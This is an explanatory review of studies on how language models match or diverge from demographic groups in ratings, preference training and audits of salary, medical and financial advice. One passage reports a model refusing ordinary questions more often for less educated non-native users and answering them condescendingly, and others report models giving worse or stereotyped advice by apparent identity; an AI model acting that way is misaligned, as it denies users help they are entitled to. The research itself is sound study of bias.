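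A model can appear to favour one group because that group rated easier posts. Suppose five people all give a crude slur the top rating of 5, and the model does too, so it matches all five. If the same people give an ambiguous joke ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can match only one of them. If one group happened to receive mostly slurs and another mostly jokes, the model will appear to favour the first group, even if both would have rated the same posts identically.

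Raters also differ in how easily they find content offensive. A dataset might have four Hispanic raters, one of whom did most of the work and scores everything a point more offensive than other people do. Models also tend to give high scores, because developers train chatbots to discourage offensive content. Their scores will then seem to match those of Hispanic people in general, because one strict rater gave most of the Hispanic ratings.

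Some groups agree among themselves more than others. If three members of one group rate a post 4, 4 and 4, and three members of another rate it 3, 4 and 5, both groups average 4. A model that answers 4 matches everyone in the first group but only one person in the second.

To compare the influence of these factors, Alipour and colleagues predicted whether a model would give exactly the same label as a rater, which happened about 60% of the time. Gender, ethnicity and the dataset barely helped predict this, with a fit of 0.015 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the overall rate. Adding the three confounders and the rater's own label raised the fit to 0.213.

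The coefficients imply that if a White rater's label matches the model's 60% of the time, a Black rater's label would match about 57% of the time, with everything else equal. If the post were two standard deviations more difficult, the White rater's label would match about 21% of the time.

Part of that contrast is unavoidable, since no single answer can match people who disagree. The effect attributed to difficulty can also include a real group difference, because disagreement between Black and White raters makes a post count as difficult. When Alipour and colleagues added the confounders, the estimated gap between Black and White raters grew, while the one between Asian and White raters shrank. The models' poorer match with Black raters therefore seems real, though small for any one rating. Alipour and colleagues found no other consistent gap, so they warn against essentialising raters.

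### Predicting one person's rating

A different test is whether knowing someone's background helps to predict their ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten sets of ratings on tasks such as detecting toxicity, irony and bias. They used regression to estimate how much of the variation in ratings followed the raters' characteristics, how much followed the text, and how much was left over. The raters' characteristics accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, depending on the dataset. The highest figure came from a dataset that also recorded people's attitudes and behaviour.

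In the POPQUORN dataset, raters' characteristics, such as age, gender and race, explained 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. The text being rated explained 29%, and the remaining 68% was explained by neither. Knowing the raters' characteristics therefore reduces the typical prediction error by only about 1.5%. The regression added up separate effects and ignored combinations, so therater characteristics' true share could be somewhat higher.

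Personal characteristics are sometimes more informative than this. In an American election survey, they explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes. However, the characteristics included political attitudes and habits, so the figure does not show that race or age alone predicts a vote.

Hu and Collier also found that persona prompting with each rater's characteristics made models' predictions slightly better on average. The gains were largest for texts on which people disagreed often but only slightly. On the election survey's questions, models did better the more the characteristics predicted people's answers, and the best model captured 81% of the variation that a regression could. When the characteristics explained less than a tenth of the variation, as in nearly all the rating datasets, even the best models made little use of them.

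Homan and colleagues report a much higher share for DICES, where race, gender, age, education and collection phase together accounted for 28% of the variation in their model. Collection phase mattered most, so this figure is weak evidence of how much demographics affect ratings.

Regression might miss patterns that a more flexible model could learn. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 5,002 Americans' judgements of whether online comments were toxic. They trained a language model with a separate output layer for each rater, so that it could learn individual habits. Then they added layers shared by everyone in the same group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled people randomly between the groups.

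Real demographic groups improved the model's accuracy no more than random groups did. For women's ratings, the accuracy score was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups, and none of the differences was significant. This test made it hard for group information to improve accuracy, because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, which would reflect any influence of gender or age.

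*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested a model on raters who were not in its training data. The study combined five datasets, including part of DICES, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text together with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

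When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, the four attributes improved its predictions, and the identification number improved them much more. With new people, the attributes made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the dataset, and there was no consistent gain for combinations that many people shared. The attributes therefore helped mostly by identifying individuals, not by providing information about groups. For example, if only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can use what it learned from his ratings of other texts.

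### Telling a model the rater's group

Some researchers hope that persona prompting can stand in for raters who are hard to recruit. For this purpose, a model only needs to reproduce the spread of ratings within a group, not predict individual ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests, and eleven were the pretrained versions of the same models.

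Each model assigned probabilities to the five points of a rating scale. Occhipinti and colleagues compared these with the ratings of real groups, using the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues. They first gave the models no information about the rater, then told them to rate as, for example, a Black person or a woman with a college degree.

Without such information, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters and were equally close to men and women. For the instruction-tuned models, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, or about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the number of raters per group, the gaps shrank, which would be expected if small groups produce noisier results, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models.

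Naming the group brought the pretrained models closer to every group. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was close to zero, but they moved closer to White people, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, and further from Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Most of the harm was on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for both women and Asian raters, and 0.087 for Black women.

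The table shows why. It gives the results for offensiveness in steps on the five-point scale.

| Group | How far the group's real average was from everyone's | How far instruction-tuned models moved when told to rate as a member |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated this difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models rated the comments as noticeably more offensive when told to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that women are easily offended.

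Closer agreement with a group's ratings doesn't prove that a model understands the group. When the prompt named no group, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Naming almost any group raised the models' politeness ratings and so brought them closer to people's, but fewer than half of the descriptions moved the ratings in the direction that group actually differed. More detailed descriptions don't reliably help, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also reports that adding attributes can reduce agreement with human raters.

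### Small averages and divisive items

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) provides the best evidence that recruiting raters from many groups is worthwhile, even though background explains so little of how they rate. The study covered eight safety datasets, including PRISM and the larger part of DICES. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity had a statistically significant effect in six of them, but accounted for only about 5% of the differences between raters on average. Raters' region of the world accounted for about the same share.

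These percentages measure whether some groups are stricter than others overall, but two equally strict groups can still object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues therefore sorted countries into four broad groups, using the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and looked for items that only one group would consider unsafe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items met this description. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries thought it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

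The 10% is a rough estimate. An item could count with only three raters per group. If only two groups had rated it, two "unsafe" votes out of three in one group and none in the other would be enough. Some of these items must have qualified by chance, and the share fell to about 3% with a stricter threshold. The country groups are also crude, and Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the map may essentialise cultures.

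Even a few such items can matter, because safety decisions usually depend on the majority vote of a small panel. If 36% of all White raters and 70% of all Black raters would call the lynching conversation unsafe, a panel of five White raters would reach an "unsafe" majority about 25% of the time, and a panel of five Black raters about 84% of the time. Majority voting would therefore widen the gap between the groups from 34 percentage points to about 59. On most other conversations the two panels might agree, which would explain why race predicts so little about a rater's judgements overall.

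Models also can't easily replace the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models and prompted two others to predict how each group of countries would judge an item. On the dataset that covered all four groups, none consistently did better than answering "unsafe" every time. Trained models were more useful for finding items likely to divide the groups, which people from different regions could then rate.

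## How training makes a model fit some groups better

A model could come to fit some groups better because of the text it learns from, the people who rate its answers, the way developers combine the ratings, or the answers raters choose from. Some researchers look for the cause by comparing published versions of a model from before and after a stage of training. This shows when a gap appears, but the cause is hard to identify because developers usually change many things between versions. Other researchers train models themselves and vary one thing at a time, which gives much better evidence of a cause.

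### The text a model learns from

If pretraining text is responsible, gaps should already exist in base models, which have only been pretrained. When Occhipinti and colleagues had models rate texts, all eleven base models came closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. The base models' gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.089, compared with 0.047 for the instruction-tuned models, so later training seems to have narrowed it. The base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most of the instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

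The narrowing may be partly an artefact of how many people from each group rated each text. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five points of the scale, and an even spread matches a varied set of ratings better than a single rating. Suppose five White raters choose five different points and the only Black rater chooses the middle one. An even spread scores 1 with the White raters and 0.7 with the Black rater, although it reflects no opinion. Having more White raters per text therefore inflates the gap, especially for base models. Even with equal numbers of raters per group, most base models still matched White raters best.

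*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of pretraining than the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, which did not vary it. Researchers trained reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data. The reward models still favoured different values depending on the base model. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma showed the same differences in their own probabilities before any preference training. Some of a base model's value biases therefore survive later training. Pretraining text is the most likely source of these differences, but the two model families also differ in other ways, and the study measured values rather than how well models fit demographic groups.

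After pretraining, developers train models on example answers, and an early study suggested that this stage widens gaps between groups. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two small models that newer ones have since overtaken. In one test, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word for the other to guess, and the models had to supply the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before training on example answers, the models got only about 5% to 8% of the words, with almost no difference between dialects. Training Mistral on one set of example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point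 to as much as 17.

These figures don't prove that the example answers favoured Americans. A base model that fails on nearly every transcript cannot show much of a gap, even if it understands American English far better. Further training may have taught the model the game and so revealed a difference that already existed after pretraining.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with public opinion in seven countries, using 245 of the questions Durmus and colleagues had collected. Before the later training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion (a point is 0.01 on the similarity score). After it, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The answers were already closer to American than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. Similarity to German and Australian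 opinion changed about as much as similarity to American opinion.

Not every effect favoured English speakers. One set of example answers was meant to be in English, but 13% of it was in other languages. The model trained on it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, but got worse at answering questions in Bengali, for which the set contained just 71 examples. These results suggest that the examples in other languages may have affected performance, but Ryan and colleagues used models that others had released, so they could not change the data to test this.

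In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base models on example answers from either WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which is synthetic. They then asked 550 questions on contested topics, adapted from PRISM, and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed. For a small Llama 3 model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points. The choice of examples therefore changed the model's stated opinions. It should also change which groups a model matches, although Bhatia and colleagues did not measure this.

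Preference training afterwards mostly had smaller effects, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points even with a standard dataset. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so a model learns little about values from comparing them. When they built pairs of answers that took clearly different positions, preference training changed the model's opinions in ways that depended on the method.

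### The people who rate the answers

Developers rarely disclose who their raters are. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model, but that most later datasets of human preferences lack such details. A widely used Anthropic dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people. For three of the four preference-trained models that Ryan and colleagues studied, GPT-4 supplied the ratings instead of people.

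Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the choice of raters matters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to questions about gender, many of them hostile, for toxicity, emotational awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. To get a wide range of answers, the researchers used a model without the usual safeguards. They sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality (extended version, 2025).

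Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', so if 40% of liberals gave an answer a high rating, about 46% of conservatives would. Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants', which would raise the same 40% to about 49%.

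Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train several versions of each of seven small models on ratings from different groups. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

| Ratings used for training | Quality judged | Average difference |
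|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Differences of this size in emotional awareness amount to about five answers in a hundred. All three differences were statistically significant, and none carried over to the other quality. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

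Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Direct preference optimization learns from contrasts between answers, not from the average rating, so a group that considers most answers emotionally aware may provide less contrast to learn from.

The experiment demonstrates that changing the raters changes the model. It does not establish whether each model suits the group that trained it, because the finished models were judged by GPT-4o mini rather than by the participants. Alipour and colleagues had found that GPT-4o mini's ratings of offensive posts agree less with Black raters than with White raters. If the same is true for emotional awareness, the models trained on White participants' ratings may have scored higher partly because GPT-4o mini's ratings are closer to those participants' own. Two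 human experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 85% of them, but this does not rule out a bias towards one group.

Members of the same group also often disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the values ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Each model had learned from conflicting opinions, some of which were more common in its group's data than in the other group's.

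Raters' preferences may also fail to reach the language model. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, Starling's ranking correlated at 0.93 with the American public's. But the language model trained with these rewards did not reproduce this ranking, and still ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did. They conclude that a reward model has little influence on topics that don't come up during training.

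### How developers pool the ratings

Even a perfectly representative panel of raters can produce a model that ignores some of them. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer answer B. The usual reward model gives each answer a single score and assumes that

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To reproduce the 70%, A's score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.85. The scores would be the same if there were no groups and every rater chose A seven times out of ten, so a consistent minority can't be detected from them. A language model that only maximises its score will always give A, which satisfies only the 70%.

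In practice, developers also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the standard method that Bhatia and colleagues describe, the model maximises its average score minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In this example, the best balance between the two is

new ratio of A to B = original ratio of A to B × (7/3)^(1/β)

If the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model will give A 70% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. The penalty reduces the majority's advantage, but it also preserves any preference the model already had. A model that originally gave A 90% of the time will give it 95% of the time when β is 1.

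Members of real demographic groups usually disagree with each other, but a model can still fit one group better than another. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group, and 60% of that group prefer A, compared with 40% of the smaller group. Overall, 56% of raters prefer A. A model that always gives A then satisfies 60% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one.

These calculations prove that pooling can create a gap, but its contribution to the gaps in real models is inferred. Ali and colleagues tested several ways of pooling, but measured only how much each reduced toxicity, not how well the resulting models served different groups. An average of three people rated each answer, and they disagreed about 85% of the time.

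| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples, and requiring unanimity leaves very few. A fairer comparison is between averaging and majority voting, which both produce one label per answer, and averaging worked much better. Three raters choosing among five ratings often produce no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than keeping a random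 rating.

How the ratings were pooled had a larger effect than who gave them. Using all ratings instead of majority votes lowered toxicity by 0.084, more than twice as much as using women's ratings instead of men's.

The rating scale mattered somewhat less. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225, and two-point ratings by 0.198. Ali and colleagues converted the original ratings to make the shorter scales and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so some of the difference may come from having less data.

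They also compared direct preference optimization with group relative policy optimization, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns to favour those that score above their average. When they trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for group relative policy optimization. Direct preference optimization reduced toxicity further, by 0.243, when toxicity was the only target. The same ratings can therefore produce quite different models depending on decisions unrelated to who the raters were.

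### The answers raters can choose from

Raters can express a preference only if one of the answers on offer satisfies it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If every answer is secular, the raters' choices cannot show that some people would have preferred a religious one.

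To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers were hand-picked to express opposite values, one was hand-picked to be balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. In most sets, the answers varied along one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression.

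People's choices averaged close to the balanced answers, but every country had many people in each corner of the map. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same requests freely. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

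The survey somewhat exaggerates how much people vary. Each person's position on an axis is based on only about seven choices, so chance alone would spread people out, whereas the models' scores average over all the requests. The main analysis also excluded every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, so it missed the cases in which people were happy with what a model normally writes. Neither problem can explain why all the models' scores fall in the same corner.

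Preference datasets usually contain several answers drawn independently from one or more models, so they inherit this uniformity. Only 15% of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably raise these shares. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised them to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

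Researchers tested how the choice of candidate answers affects training by training models on three versions of PRISM. The questions were the same in each, but the answers came from one model sampled independently, from the original 21 models, or from one model asked for diverse answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as traditional values. When the answers were sampled independently, whether from one model or 21, the trained models expressed that value more than they had before training only about half the time, as expected by chance. When one model was asked for diverse answers, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

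Only the answers on offer differed, so the result convincingly shows that they limit what a model can learn. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that preference training has little effect when the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. But a simulated rater that always applies one value is far more consistent than any person, so the effect may be smaller with real raters.

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study disagreement over the same answers. The typical participant took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can also learn more about each person.

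### Training for several groups at once

Pluralistic alignment refers to methods that try to serve people with conflicting preferences. Ali and colleagues describe three approaches from earlier work: a model can present several reasonable answers, vary its answers in proportion to the opinions of a population, or adapt to a particular perspective. Presenting several answers works when a user wants an overview, but not when they want a single condolence message. The 70/30 example shows what happens when the model must choose one answer.

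| Rule for choosing an answer | Satisfied in the 70% group | Satisfied in the 30% group | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Give A 70% of the time and B 30% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Give A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each user the answer they prefer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the first three rules, giving A and B equally often is best for whichever group fares worse, but it satisfies the fewest people overall. Matching the population is a compromise, but it still gives most of the minority the answer they don't prefer. The last rule avoids the conflict but requires knowing each user's preference.

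*DVMap* (2026), from Tianjin University, argues that national labels hide differences within countries. It uses 56,152 training samples from the World Values Survey and looks for combinations of demographic attributes shared by people who mostly agree. This should make predictions about those people more accurate, but it helps less with people whose demographic peers disagree.

In the earlier example with a larger and a smaller group, 60% of the smaller group preferred B. A model that gives B to everyone in that group and A to everyone else raises the smaller group's satisfaction from 40% to 60%, which closes the gap between the groups. It still gives 40% of each group the answer they don't prefer, and members of the smaller group who prefer A now get B because of their demographic category.

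## How answers change with the user's apparent identity

To give each user the answer they prefer, a model needs information about their preferences, which it rarely has. It often has hints about who the user is, though, and these can change its answers even when nobody has asked it to adapt. Researchers measure these changes with audits, in which they send a model the same request many times, varying only a demographic cue, and compare the answers.

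### The audit design

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a model what starting salary a software engineer with three years' experience should request in Seattle. Half the requests give the user a typically female name and half a typically male one. If everything else is identical and the average recommendation differs by more than chance would explain, the names caused the difference. Social scientists had already used this design to detect discrimination by people, for example by sending employers matching résumés under different names.

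An audit is good evidence that a cue to the user's identity changes a model's answers. To call the change a bias, researchers must also assume that the right answer doesn't depend on the user's group. This assumption is safe when a user asks whether an employer must pay overtime. It is less safe for medical questions, because the same symptom can have different likely causes in men and women. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) had a doctor check that the right answers to their medical questions were the same for everyone. Their salary questions stated the job, company, location, education and experience, which left no legitimate reason to consider the user's identity.

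Different answers only show that a model is inconsistent. If it recommends $95,000 to one user and $100,000 to another, either figure might be more realistic. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out who got the worse advice.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* distinguishes first-person fairness, which concerns effects on users, from third-person fairness, which concerns institutions that use AI to make decisions about other people.

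### Dialect and education in 2024

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, an influential early audit of third-person fairness, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on African American English. They inserted 2,019 tweets in this dialect and their Standard American English translations, one at a time, into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared how likely the models were to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

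GPT-4 linked the dialect most strongly to the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans directly, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the adjectives for the dialect were closest to the stereotypes that Americans reported in 1933, while those for the named group were closest to the stereotypes reported in 2012.

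Hofmann and colleagues also had the models judge imaginary defendants, with a short text by each defendant as the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These results show that the wording of a text can affect a model's judgement of its writer, but they don't predict what a current system would do, because no court decides cases this way and most of the models are now very old.

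GPT-3.5, which had preference training, produced more favourable adjectives for African Americans than GPT-3, which had none, but showed no clear improvement for African American English. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers remove the racism they know to look for. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of preference training.

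Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, studied first-person fairness using questions with known answers. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B a short biography of the user, followed by a question from either a set of 817 about common misconceptions or a set of 1,000 from science exams. As a control, they also asked the questions without a biography.

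All three models answered questions about misconceptions less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Accuracy fell less on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the control. When it refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking about 44% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. It told one user that a question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village".

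The model clearly gave these users worse answers, since it answered the same questions correctly for other people. But it is uncertain how often this happened to real users, who seldom include a biography with a question. A language model wrote most of the biographies in the study, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these contained caricatures that may have exaggerated the results. When they adapted real biographies of doctoral students from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 answered about equally well for all three countries, while Claude Opus did worse for Iranians.

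### Real conversations as cues

Kearney and colleagues wanted more natural cues, so they placed each PRISM conversation before questions about medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. They varied only the conversation that came before each question. They tested two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

Each group has two scores. The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which a model's answers differed significantly between that group and a reference group, such as women and men. The bias score measures whether the differences consistently run in one direction. If a model recommends higher salaries to women for half the jobs and lower ones for the other half, its sensitivity score will be high and its bias score close to zero.

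In some areas, the answers differed significantly between women and men, or between Black and White users, on more than half of the questions. Chance would produce about 5%. But each question was asked after thousands of conversations, so even tiny differences could be statistically significant. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues also selected the questions each model was least certain about, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer.

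The consistent biases in recommended salary, where size is easy to judge, were small, with the largest average difference just over $400. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Other results are more worrying if they hold outside the test. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules did not depend on gender. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor and more likely to get politically conservative answers to factual questions.

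The two models showed largely similar biases in medicine (correlation 0.68) and politics (0.81). In law the correlation was −0.52, so groups that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable ones from the other. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another.

Real conversations also differ in subject, length and tone. Kirk and colleagues found that the topics people raised in PRISM varied somewhat with gender and age, so a model's answers may differ between groups because of the topic rather than the user's identity. Some participants also stated their identity outright. Most of PRISM's Black participants came from Africa, so the results for Black users are not specifically about Black Americans.

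### Advice on pay and money

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Harvard and MIT researchers Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) collected 86,000 responses to requests for help with negotiating a job offer. In 6,000 of these requests, users stated their gender and asked open questions. Men received salary recommendations that were $2,408 higher on average than women did.

The other 80,000 requests signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended more to men, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap ($15,915) was about ten times as large as Llama 3.3 70B's ($1,594). The average of $5,820 is therefore a poor guide to any one model. All the names were stereotypically White, so the study cannot show whether the gap is the same for other groups.

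Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate. The models ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. Remote work had the largest odds ratio, 2.32. If half of the lists for men placed it in the top ten, about 70% of the lists for women would. The study also had 500 Americans rate how strongly they associated each item with breadwinners or caregivers. The more strongly they associated an item with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.71.

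The models could be making an accurate guess, since women may on average value flexibility more than men. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination even if the average is correct. They add that workplaces and expectations about childcare shape those preferences, and cite research in which the gender gap in stated preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people saw how much pay they would lose over the long term.

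Their reply is convincing for this use, because the model could ask what the candidate wants. The accuracy argument is also weaker for salary than for the ranking. A preference for remote work may be a reason to negotiate for it, but it doesn't reduce the salary a qualified candidate can ask for. Born and colleagues did not test whether candidates follow the advice, so its effect on their pay is unknown.

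*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), which looks at the employer's side of hiring, compared models' salary estimates for matched résumés that differed in apparent race and gender. In one set of comparisons, the résumé that suggested a man got the higher estimate every time, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Racial differences varied much more from model to model and are harder to interpret, because the models often did not recognise the intended group. When asked, they identified Native American résumés correctly in 48% of answers and White ones in 8%.

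*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) reports much larger gaps. The audit collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o to invented Indian users who differed in attributes such as gender, caste, education and district. GPT-4o estimated each user's current wealth, income and savings, gave advice, and projected the same amounts after the advice. When caste and district were not given, its estimated total for men was 60.1% higher than for women before the advice and 46.8% higher after they followed it.

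Those percentages compare averages, which a few very large estimates can dominate. The medians, which show the typical user, were much closer.

| Total wealth, income and savings | Women | Men | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before advice | 165,400 rupees | 264,700 rupees | 60.1% |
| Median before advice | 25,000 rupees | 27,000 rupees | 8% |
| Average after advice | 263,600 rupees | 386,900 rupees | 46.8% |
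| Median after advice | 100,000 rupees | 120,000 rupees | 20% |

Most of the very large estimates were for older users. GPT-4o estimated the average wealth of 70-year-olds at about fifty times that of 25-year-olds. When the prompt named the user's district, the average gap before advice fell to 2.5%, possibly because that part of the audit included no older users. All its users were the same age, and their low average wealth suggests that they were young. Mahajan instead interprets the smaller gap as a sign that the model relies less on gender when given the user's district.

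Caste labels also had a large effect. Average projected resources were about 73,000 rupees lower for users in Other Backward Classes than for users in the General category, and about 113,000 rupees lower for users in Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. All but the General category are official categories for historically disadvantaged groups.

The right answer in this audit probably depends on the group. Indian women and members of lower castes have less wealth on average, so a model guessing a stranger's wealth will be more accurate if it uses this information. Mahajan treats the higher estimates for men and the General category as evidence that the data are realistic, but then counts the same differences as bias. The differences in the advice are better evidence of a problem. In a language model's comparison of matching responses, men more often got suggestions about investing and starting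 a business, while women more often got suggestions about cautious saving, community support and working from home. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the 200 judgements they checked, although a simple count of financial keywords showed little difference in topics.

*RupeeBias* (2026) covers more of Indian society, with 87 demographic identifiers that go beyond caste. It also uses prompts in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians write online.

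### Language and stated country

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the effect of the language a user writes in from the effect of the country they say they are from. The audit gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users in ten countries. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the 840 responses on a scale from 1 (advice that puts family and authority first) to 5 (advice that puts the individual first).

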